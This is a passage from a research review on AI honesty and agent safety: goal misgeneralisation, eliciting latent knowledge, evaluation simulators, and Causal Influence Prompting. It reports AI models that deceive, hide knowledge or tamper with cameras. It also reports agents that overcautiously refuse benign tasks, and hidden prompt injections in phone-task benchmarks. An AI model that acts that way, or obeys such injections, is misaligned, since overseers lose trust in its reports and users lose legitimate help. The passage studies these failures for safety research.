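The most useful tests involve changes that a model cannot handle by repeating familiar facts. Singh and colleagues observed recovery when they described a change, which is some evidence of flexible knowledge, but advice about problems such as read-only folders is common in training text. *ScrambleToolBench*, which leading models struggled with, is a stricter test because it reassigns tools, so what a model has read about a tool may no longer be true.

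## What behaviour cannot reveal about goals and honesty

The methods for recovering a world model from an agent's choices require the experimenter to know the agent's goal. But a system's behaviour in training may not reveal whether it is pursuing what its developers rewarded. This limits how well anyone can predict what the system will do in new conditions. It also makes it hard to train a system to say what it believes about things that people cannot check.

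### Predicting an agent in new conditions

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer who has watched an agent in one environment can conclude about its behaviour in another. Their assumptions are generous to the observer:

- The agent acts as if it had a causal model of its environment, and makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model.
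- The agent is "grounded", which means that its model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the environment where the observer watched it.
- The observer knows the agent's utility and has seen enough to estimate the results of every decision. For this, the agent must sometimes have made decisions it considered inferior, perhaps while exploring.

The observer has seen the agent in only one environment, unlike in the 2024 theorem, so the agent's model could still imply many different things about other conditions.

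In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and tries to help as many patients as possible. There are five equally common types of patient, but the AI can't see which type a patient is. The table's last two columns give two models the AI might have of what would happen if every patient also took a second drug that ensures good blood pressure.

| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | What works without the drug | What works with it, first model | What works with it, second model |
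|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | A | A | A |
| 2 | Poor | A | Neither | B |
| 3 | Poor | B | A | B |
| 4 | Good | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | A | B |

Without the drug, A works for 60% of patients and B for 40%, and both models predict this correctly. With the drug, the first model predicts that A works for 80% and B for 20%, while the second predicts 40% for A and 80% for B. An AI with the first model will choose A and an AI with the second will choose B, but the record doesn't show which model the AI has.

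The record does limit how often A and B could work with the drug. The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already good. They include everyone in types 1 and 4, so A must work for at least 40% of all patients and B for at least 20%. The record doesn't show how the other 60% would respond with good blood pressure, so A could work for up to 100% of patients and B for up to 80%. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

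The first theorem in the paper generalizes this reasoning. Suppose an intervention sets Z to z, utility Y is either 0 or 1, and the agent has no other information about the case. The observer can rule out a decision d\* if and only if there is another decision d for which

P_d(Y = 1, Z = z) > P_d\*(Y = 1, Z = z) + 1 − P_d\*(Z = z),

where P_d is the probability of a result when the agent chooses d. The left side is the worst that d could do after the intervention, and the right side is the best that d\* could do.

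Prediction is easier when the new conditions were already common. Suppose 90% of patients had good blood pressure without the drug, and A worked for 80% of those patients and B for 30%. With the drug, A would work for 72% to 82% of all patients and B for 27% to 37%, so the observer could rule out B.

Watching the agent in several environments or knowing part of the causal graph narrows the ranges further. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, the observer can't rule out any decision.

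Behaviour reveals even less about whether an agent considers its decisions fair. Bellot and colleagues use a counterfactual definition of fairness, under which a decision is fair if the person affected would have fared equally well as a member of another group. They prove that any record of behaviour is compatible with the agent believing that its decisions are anything from perfectly fair to very unfair in this sense.

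### When the goal is uncertain too

So far, the observer has known the agent's utility. But the medical AI might have learned its own notion of health, which usually agrees with the measure the developers rewarded. When the observer knows the AI's goal, A's advantage over B in the example could be as low as 40% − 80%, or −0.4 on the utility scale. If the AI's notion of health agrees with the developers' measure in at least 90% of the cases where a patient does well, Bellot and colleagues can guarantee only that the advantage is at least −0.64. If the observer doesn't know how the AI's notion relates to the developers' measure, the limit falls to −1, the lowest possible value, and the record is useless for predicting the AI's choice.

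A strong statistical link between the rewarded goal and the learned one therefore helps, but two goals can agree perfectly in training and still diverge elsewhere. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal influence diagrams to define this problem. They call a training environment ambiguous between the training objective U and another utility Ũ if U and Ũ have the same optimal policies under every training condition.

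An agent misgeneralises its goal if:

- its policy is optimal for U under every training condition
- under some new conditions, its policy is optimal for Ũ but does very badly by U

The second requirement distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from ordinary incompetence. The CoinRun agent, for example, still played well but ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if training could produce any agent that is optimal for U in an ambiguous environment, it may produce one that misgeneralises. Their proof uses an agent that pursues Ũ perfectly under all conditions. Because the environment is ambiguous, this agent is also optimal for U throughout training, so training could produce it.

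Such an agent can have a perfect causal model of the world, which is just as useful for pursuing the wrong goal.

### Truthfulness and honesty

The paper applies this result to a problem that *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes. Suppose a model predicts what cameras will show if people carry out a plan. Some plans would involve tampering with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever is really happening. The model may "know" about the tampering, but training it to predict camera images doesn't teach it to tell anyone.

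In a causal influence diagram, the variables with arrows into a decision are observable to whoever makes the decision, and all the others are latent. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine is latent for the developers because the reports don't include it. They can't make the reward depend directly on whether the sun was shining, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to utility.

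An AI may know more than its developers about a latent variable because it has better sensors or because it draws better conclusions from the same data. For example, a drone and its operator might both receive the readings from a laser scanner, but only the drone can work out an object's shape from them.

Let D be the AI's answer to a question about a variable Y. The paper distinguishes two properties:

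- The answer is truthful if D = Y.
- The answer is honest if it is a value y that maximizes P_A(Y = y | pa), where P_A is probability according to the AI's own model and pa is what the AI observes.

A football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman and wrongly rules a player offside is honest but not truthful. A referee who ignores a correct report because he wrongly believes the linesmen have taken bribes is also honest, but has a bad model of the situation. Unlike deception under the causal definition, honesty doesn't depend on what the speaker intends. It also requires only a best guess, so an AI that thinks there is a 60% chance it was sunny can honestly say that it was.

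For sufficiently capable agents, honesty and truthfulness coincide if the agent's observations always determine the right answer. By the 2024 theorem, an agent with low enough regret has a model close to the true one, and the true model gives the right answer a probability of 1. Once the agent's model gives that answer a probability above one half, its best guess is correct, so its answers are honest exactly when they are true.

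Rewarding true answers also encourages honesty in less capable agents, since an agent's best guess is the answer it expects to bring the most reward. But developers can't reward true answers to questions whose answers they can't check. They also want the system to remain honest after training, when its answers bring no reward.

### Correct code, or code that looks correct

Suppose developers train an AI to judge whether programs are correct, using a human engineer's labels. They include only programs that the engineer can judge reliably, so every label is right. After training, they ask about programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Two kinds of agent would have done equally well in training:

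| Program | Engineer's label | Agent that reports what is correct | Agent that reports what the engineer would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Has an obvious bug | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Has a subtle bug (not in training) | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

Friedl and colleagues call the second kind an evaluation simulator. It may know about the subtle bug, but it answers as the engineer would.

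They prove two theorems about such agents. The first is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Mistakes are learnable if, in some training cases, the best guess at the evaluator's verdict differs from the best guess at the truth, given what the agent observes. An agent is robustly capable if it maximizes the training reward under every shift.

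For example, suppose the engineer fails to notice a certain kind of bug 80% of the time. When the agent recognizes this bug, calling the program correct earns the reward 80% of the time, and calling it incorrect earns the reward only 20% of the time. Random mistakes don't favour the wrong answer in this way. If the engineer mislabelled 10% of all programs at random, the true answer would still earn the reward 90% of the time.

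The second theorem concerns an evaluator who is always right in training but makes mistakes under some other conditions. If the training method does not distinguish between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

According to the theorems, developers who include programs that the engineer systematically misjudges reward the AI for repeating those mistakes. Without such programs, though, the labels can't distinguish an honest agent from a simulator.

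Developers can partly get around this by planting subtle bugs themselves, since they then know the right labels. An agent that imitates the engineer would fail on these programs, but one that imitates the people who planted the bugs would pass. With better evaluation, the simulator is right more often, but the ambiguity remains as long as the evaluators would make some mistakes only outside training.

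### How much the impossibility theorem rules out

The second theorem shows only that training *may* produce a simulator, and it gives no probability. A training method is defined as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either, so the conclusion follows almost immediately from assuming indifference. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for identifying what a solution must provide, which is a reason to expect the honest agent other than its success in training.

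The abstract makes the broader claim that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. Such a method could still favour an honest agent over a simulator that earns the same reward, for example because the honest agent's answers follow a simpler rule. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine an agent's internal activity, which could differ between the two agents even when their answers are the same.

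The first theorem doesn't depend on indifference, but it assumes an optimal agent. Real training may stop before a model has learned all its evaluator's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperformed the weaker model. One proposed explanation is that training stopped before the strong model had learned the weaker one's errors. If so, further training on the same labels could make the strong model less accurate.

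Another assumption is that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. Suppose a weather model works with millions of values for air pressure and humidity, and nothing in it corresponds to what people mean by "a pleasant day". The definition of honesty then doesn't specify an honest answer to "Was it a pleasant day?" ARC called translating between an AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty. Assuming this difficulty away weakens the more hopeful result that sufficiently capable agents are truthful whenever they are honest, but not the impossibility theorem, which shows that honesty can't be guaranteed even when the variables are shared.

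### Could training favour honesty anyway?

Friedl and colleagues give proofs but no experiment, and nobody appears to have published a reply or a direct test since the paper came out in June 2026. But other experiments provide evidence about whether training is really indifferent.

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed language models a list of obviously true and obviously false statements, labelled true or false. The labels therefore fitted both "what is true" and "what sounds true". The researchers then asked about surprising facts, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than a year there, and about common misconceptions. The rule a model followed switched repeatedly between versions saved at different points in its pretraining. The researchers suggest that the text a model has recently trained on may determine which rule it follows. The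 labels were examples in a prompt, not rewards, but the result makes it hard to assume that models will reliably answer with what is true rather than what sounds true.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to influence which rule a model learns by telling it how reliable its evaluator was. They trained a small model to check simple sums, and part of its reward came from agreeing with users who were wrong. In each prompt, they told the model how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When told after training that its evaluator couldn't be swayed at all, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without this information. But the method failed in three of the nine runs, which differed only in their random seed.

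The paper also discusses the hope that honesty is the simplest rule that fits the feedback. It notes that this is less likely when people's mistakes are easy to describe. For example, "agree with the user" is a simple rule that explains many of the errors in human ratings.

ARC had already looked for ways to make training favour honesty. One idea was to reward answers that are hard to predict from what people can see, since an honest system's answers also depend on things people can't see. But ARC's *ELK prize results* describe a counterexample in which a simulator could use the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that a person would find plausible. Its answers would also be hard to predict, without being any more honest.

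Developers could also avoid relying on an evaluator's verdict. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) reports training a model to give deceptive answers, then retraining it with a "peer prediction" score based on other models' answers rather than on correct labels. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy. The second theorem doesn't cover this kind of reward, but the more general result about misgeneralised goals applies if a dishonest policy could earn the same scores.

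### Looking for the truth inside the network

If an evaluation simulator represents the right answer internally, it may be possible to read that answer from its internal activity. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Honesty Is a Race*. They trained a small language model on logic problems that ask whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. Answering "it follows" earned some reward even without a proof, but "it doesn't follow" earned reward only with a valid demonstration. Under some versions of this reward, the model almost stopped answering "it doesn't follow".

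The researchers fitted a probe to the model's internal activity before this training. In ten models that became dishonest in this way, the probe could still tell the two kinds of problem apart. Given a random problem of each kind, it ranked the pair correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

However, training had shifted the internal activity. With its original cutoff, the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of the problems where the conclusion didn't follow. The information was still there, but reading it correctly required a new cutoff, which would be hard to choose without knowing the right answers.

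A probe can also pick up something other than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested probing and prompting methods that learn either from easy labelled questions or from no labels. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were accurate, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. On maths problems, the methods did worse when the prompt said that someone agreed with a randomly chosen answer. Combining several methods only partly helped.

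These failures resemble the ambiguity in the code example. A pattern that matches the truth on questions people can check may also match what people believe, and truth and belief may differ on harder questions. Internal evidence gives researchers more ways to tell which one the pattern tracks, such as changing the pattern and seeing whether the model's answers and actions change as they should. To practise, researchers need models in which they have deliberately hidden knowledge. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) presents one that conceals what it knows about security flaws in code and resisted every elicitation method its developers tested.

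## Language models that draw their own influence diagrams

Researchers usually draw the diagram for an incentive analysis by hand, for a situation they understand well. An agent that controls somebody's phone can receive any request and encounter anything on the screen, so nobody can draw its diagrams in advance. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) instead have a language model draw a diagram for each task. The agent refers to the diagram while it works, and the model revises it as new information comes in. This is meant to make agents notice harmful consequences before they act.

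### From instruction to diagram

Causal Influence Prompting (CIP) starts by giving the model the user's instruction and a list of the actions available to the agent. The model builds the diagram by calling constructor functions. One adds a node with a name, type and description, and another adds an arrow with an explanation of the influence. The prompt includes instructions to identify any risks and to label each utility node as "helpful" or "safety". A verifier function then checks for structural mistakes, such as loops and disconnected parts, but it cannot check whether the influences shown by the arrows are real. If it finds a mistake, it returns an error message.

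The method then converts the diagram into text and adds it to the agent's prompt. Before each action, the agent must identify which node matches the current stage of the task, which actions would help, and which harmful consequences appear in the diagram. After each action, the model receives the result and can add nodes and arrows or rewrite their descriptions. It skips this revision if it has identified no new risk.

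In one test, a user asked the agent to forward the most recent message to John. OpenAI's GPT-4o drew this diagram:

| Node | Kind | Arrows into it |
|---|---|---|
| User instruction | Chance | None |
| Identify message to forward | Decision | User instruction |
| Choose action to forward message | Decision | Identify message to forward |
| Successful message forwarding | Utility (helpful) | Choose action to forward message |
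| Privacy violation | Utility (safety) | Choose action to forward message |

GPT-4o described the last node as the risk of sending a message without proper consent or to the wrong person. The most recent message contained a verification code, and the agent explained the risk and asked the user for consent. Another GPT-4o agent, with an ordinary safety prompt and no diagram, also explained that it should not share sensitive information, but then shared the message.

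### Safety gains and lost tasks

Hahm and colleagues compared CIP with a basic prompt and with existing safety prompts, which tell the agent to look for risks before it acts. They used three benchmarks:

- MobileSafetyBench, where an agent controls a simulated Android phone, with 35 risky tasks and 35 low-risk ones
- RedCode-Exec, with 4,050 tests of whether a coding agent will write or run harmful code
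- AgentHarm, with 176 harmful requests, such as help with fraud, and 176 similar but benign ones

With CIP, GPT-4o refused 80% of the risky phone tasks, 54 percentage points more than with the safety prompt. The gain was 16 points on RedCode-Exec and 13 on AgentHarm, where the safety prompt already led agents to refuse many of the openly harmful requests. On RedCode-Exec, all four models improved:

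| Model | Refusals, basic prompt | Refusals, safety prompt | Refusals, CIP | Harmful code succeeded, safety prompt | Harmful code succeeded, CIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.8% | 30.8% | 46.9% | 54.2% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.9% | 26.0% | 48.2% | 45.7% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.1% | 42.3% | 50.7% | 42.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 22.3% | 34.8% | 59.9% | 52.1% |

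These models all date from 2024, so the figures may not carry over to current agents.

The agents also became less helpful. GPT-4o's and Claude's completion rates on the low-risk phone tasks were up to 14 points lower than with the other prompts, although the paper's introduction reports no noticeable side effects on these tasks. The drop was mainly because the agents asked for consent before reading text messages. Asking ends the task in this benchmark, whereas a real user could say yes. Agents also did worse on AgentHarm's benign tasks, refusing, for example, to buy distilled water on the dark web. Each action cost about three times as much as with the other prompts.

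Ten further phone tasks hid a malicious instruction in something the agent would read, such as a social media post. GPT-4o resisted one of these attacks without CIP and seven with it, while Claude went from seven to all ten. Gemini resisted one and Qwen three, with or without CIP. These two models sometimes responded to the hidden instruction by adding incorrect nodes to the diagram.

### Does the diagram help, or only the prompt?

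The experiments do not separate the effect of the diagram from the effect of the instructions that come with it. The CIP prompt also includes instructions to explain the harmful consequences and to judge whether following the user's instruction is safe. Those additions alone might produce much of the gain. The existing safety prompts are only a partial control, because they are worded differently and involve much less computation.

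In the one relevant ablation, the researchers kept the initial diagram fixed, and GPT-4o refused only 37.1% of the risky phone tasks, so most of the 54-point gain came from revising the diagram. In one task, the user told the agent to follow Brian's suggestion in a text message, and the agent could learn only from the conversation that Brian was planning a theft. Revision added less than two points on the other two benchmarks, where the danger is usually clear from the request itself.

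But the revision prompt includes an instruction to describe every risk in what the agent has just seen. Removing revision therefore removes both the diagram updates and a second safety check at each step. A plain list of risks, updated just as often, might work equally well.

A better test would keep the wording the same and change only the arrows. *NoisyCausal* (2026) reports such a test for questions about cause and effect. Accuracy fell when a randomly rewired graph replaced the correct one in the prompt, which suggests that language models can use a graph's structure. However, shuffling the variable names also lowered accuracy by 17 points. The agents in the safety benchmarks may likewise have relied heavily on labels such as "privacy violation".

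### How this differs from incentive analysis

In CIP, the agent just reads the influence diagrams. They contain no probabilities or utilities, and nobody applies a graphical criterion to them or calculates an optimal policy.

Taken literally, GPT-4o's diagram leaves out information that its decision depends on. The content of the message is not a node, so an agent with only the information in the diagram would treat a verification code and a lunch invitation alike. No arrow runs from the user's instruction to the choice of how to forward the message, so formally the agent has forgotten the instruction when it makes that choice. In a published diagram for a coding task, "execute code" and "reject task" are separate decisions, although they are two options for the same decision. The verifier's structural checks don't catch mistakes like these.

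A causal influence diagram should also represent what the agent actually knows and pursues. A model that draws its own diagram records the options and goals it reports, but something else, such as a habit from training, may drive its choice. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found signs of such a gap in GPT-OSS-20B, which had to fetch a key and pass through a locked door in a small grid. They interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the model announced a decision, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. In three failures, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose it anyway.

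Written reasoning can still affect what an agent does. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning from a different decision, its choice tended to follow that reasoning. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which agents decided whether to move files that might be locked. The small model Qwen3-8B never moved a locked file in 114 pairs of cases when it used its own reasoning, but it did so in 43 of them when given reasoning written for an unlocked version of the file.

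A diagram in the prompt could therefore steer an agent even if it misdescribes the agent's motives. Steering is enough for CIP, but incentive analysis requires an accurate description.

### What PyCID could check

CIP builds its diagrams with PyCID, the Causal Incentives Working Group's software library, but uses none of its tests for incentives. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) shows that these tests need only the diagram's arrows and labels for the decision and utility nodes. The software then lists the variables that could have value of information, value of control, a response incentive or an instrumental control incentive. If the user supplies probabilities and utilities, PyCID can also compute optimal policies and the effects of interventions.

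The incentive tests cover only diagrams with a single decision, and the Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* page still describes them this way for version 0.8.2. GPT-4o's diagram has two decisions, so somebody would have to redraw it first. One possible version is:

| Node | Kind | Arrows into it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Chance | None |
| Content of the message | Chance | None |
| Action | Decision | Instruction, content |
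| What John learns | Chance | Content, action |
| Task completed | Utility | Instruction, action |
| Privacy | Utility | What John learns |

For this diagram, PyCID would report that the content can have value of information and a response incentive. An optimal agent might therefore have to treat a verification code differently from other messages. PyCID would also report a possible instrumental control incentive on what John learns. A monitoring program could use these results to pause an agent whenever the agent might gain by influencing what someone knows or believes.

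PyCID could not have produced these warnings from GPT-4o's original diagram, which has no node for the content or for what John learns. The software analyzes only the diagram it is given and does not detect anything missing from it.

### How accurate are model-written graphs?

Hahm and colleagues judged the diagrams by the agents' behaviour rather than by comparing them with correct diagrams. Other researchers have tested language models on ordinary causal graphs, which have no decisions or utilities. In some tests the models drew far too many arrows, and in others they left out most of the arrows that belonged there.

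*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on six published graphs by asking, for each pair of variables, whether one directly causes the other. The models mistook 40% of indirect effects for direct ones and accepted 36% of arrows that pointed the wrong way. In more than 80% of these errors, they stated a confidence of at least 80%. For the largest graph, with 186 variables, on average fewer than 2% of the arrows they proposed were correct.

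Stronger models can do better. In *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested six models on Asia, a medical network with eight variables. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect, while several weaker models made mistakes such as drawing an arrow straight from smoking to shortness of breath, skipping the diseases in between. But Asia is a standard textbook example, and *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that the small model gpt-5-nano could recite almost the whole network from memory. A high score on Asia is therefore weak evidence of causal knowledge.

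In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) gave models a task closer to drawing a diagram for an agent, which was to read the text of 292 academic papers and reconstruct each paper's causal diagram. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.85 out of 1 for the validity of its arrows but only 0.31 for how many of the paper's arrows it captured. Models almost never reversed an arrow. Giving them the names of all the variables helped little. Some omissions are understandable, because about 12% of the variables did not appear in the text and researchers disagree about which influences are worth drawing.

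Missing arrows are more dangerous than extra ones because they can hide a real instrumental control incentive, while an extra arrow can only cause a false alarm. Replacing a chain with one direct arrow, as in GPT-4o's diagram, also hides the variables in between. But if a model connects nearly everything, PyCID will report possible incentives nearly everywhere, and people will learn to ignore the warnings.

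### Should models supply the arrows at all?

In *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue against letting language models draw their own causal graphs in scientific research, where algorithms infer these graphs from data under stated assumptions. They warn that if a model adds an arrow, chooses its direction or supplies a prior probability for it, nobody can later tell whether the arrow reflects the data, a common belief, the wording of the prompt or an invention. They would let models inspect data, explain assumptions, run established algorithms and help interpret the results. A model's suggestion could enter the graph only if a user or expert explicitly adopted it as an assumption. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) takes a similar position.

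The best evidence on the other side comes from *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2026). The study combined graphs from three inexpensive language models with graphs that statistical algorithms learned from data, and disguised the variables' names to make the models less likely to recognize the networks. The models found only 60% of the true arrows, compared with 80% for the algorithms. But 96% of the arrows the models found pointed in the right direction, compared with 77% for the algorithms. The combined graph was more accurate than the better of its two sources in 22 of 26 networks.

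Even if language models are only "causal parrots", the written knowledge they repeat can help determine the direction of arrows that the data don't determine. But a better average score doesn't answer Zheng and colleagues' question of what justifies each arrow in a new graph, where nobody can look up the truth.

Their standard is too strict for CIP, since an agent about to forward a message has no dataset from which to learn a graph. A model-written diagram is good enough as a source of warnings, because a false arrow to "privacy violation" usually results in only one unnecessary question to the user. But it isn't reliable enough to show that an agent has no incentive to cause harm, since one missing arrow could undermine that conclusion, and the model that left it out might be the one being examined.
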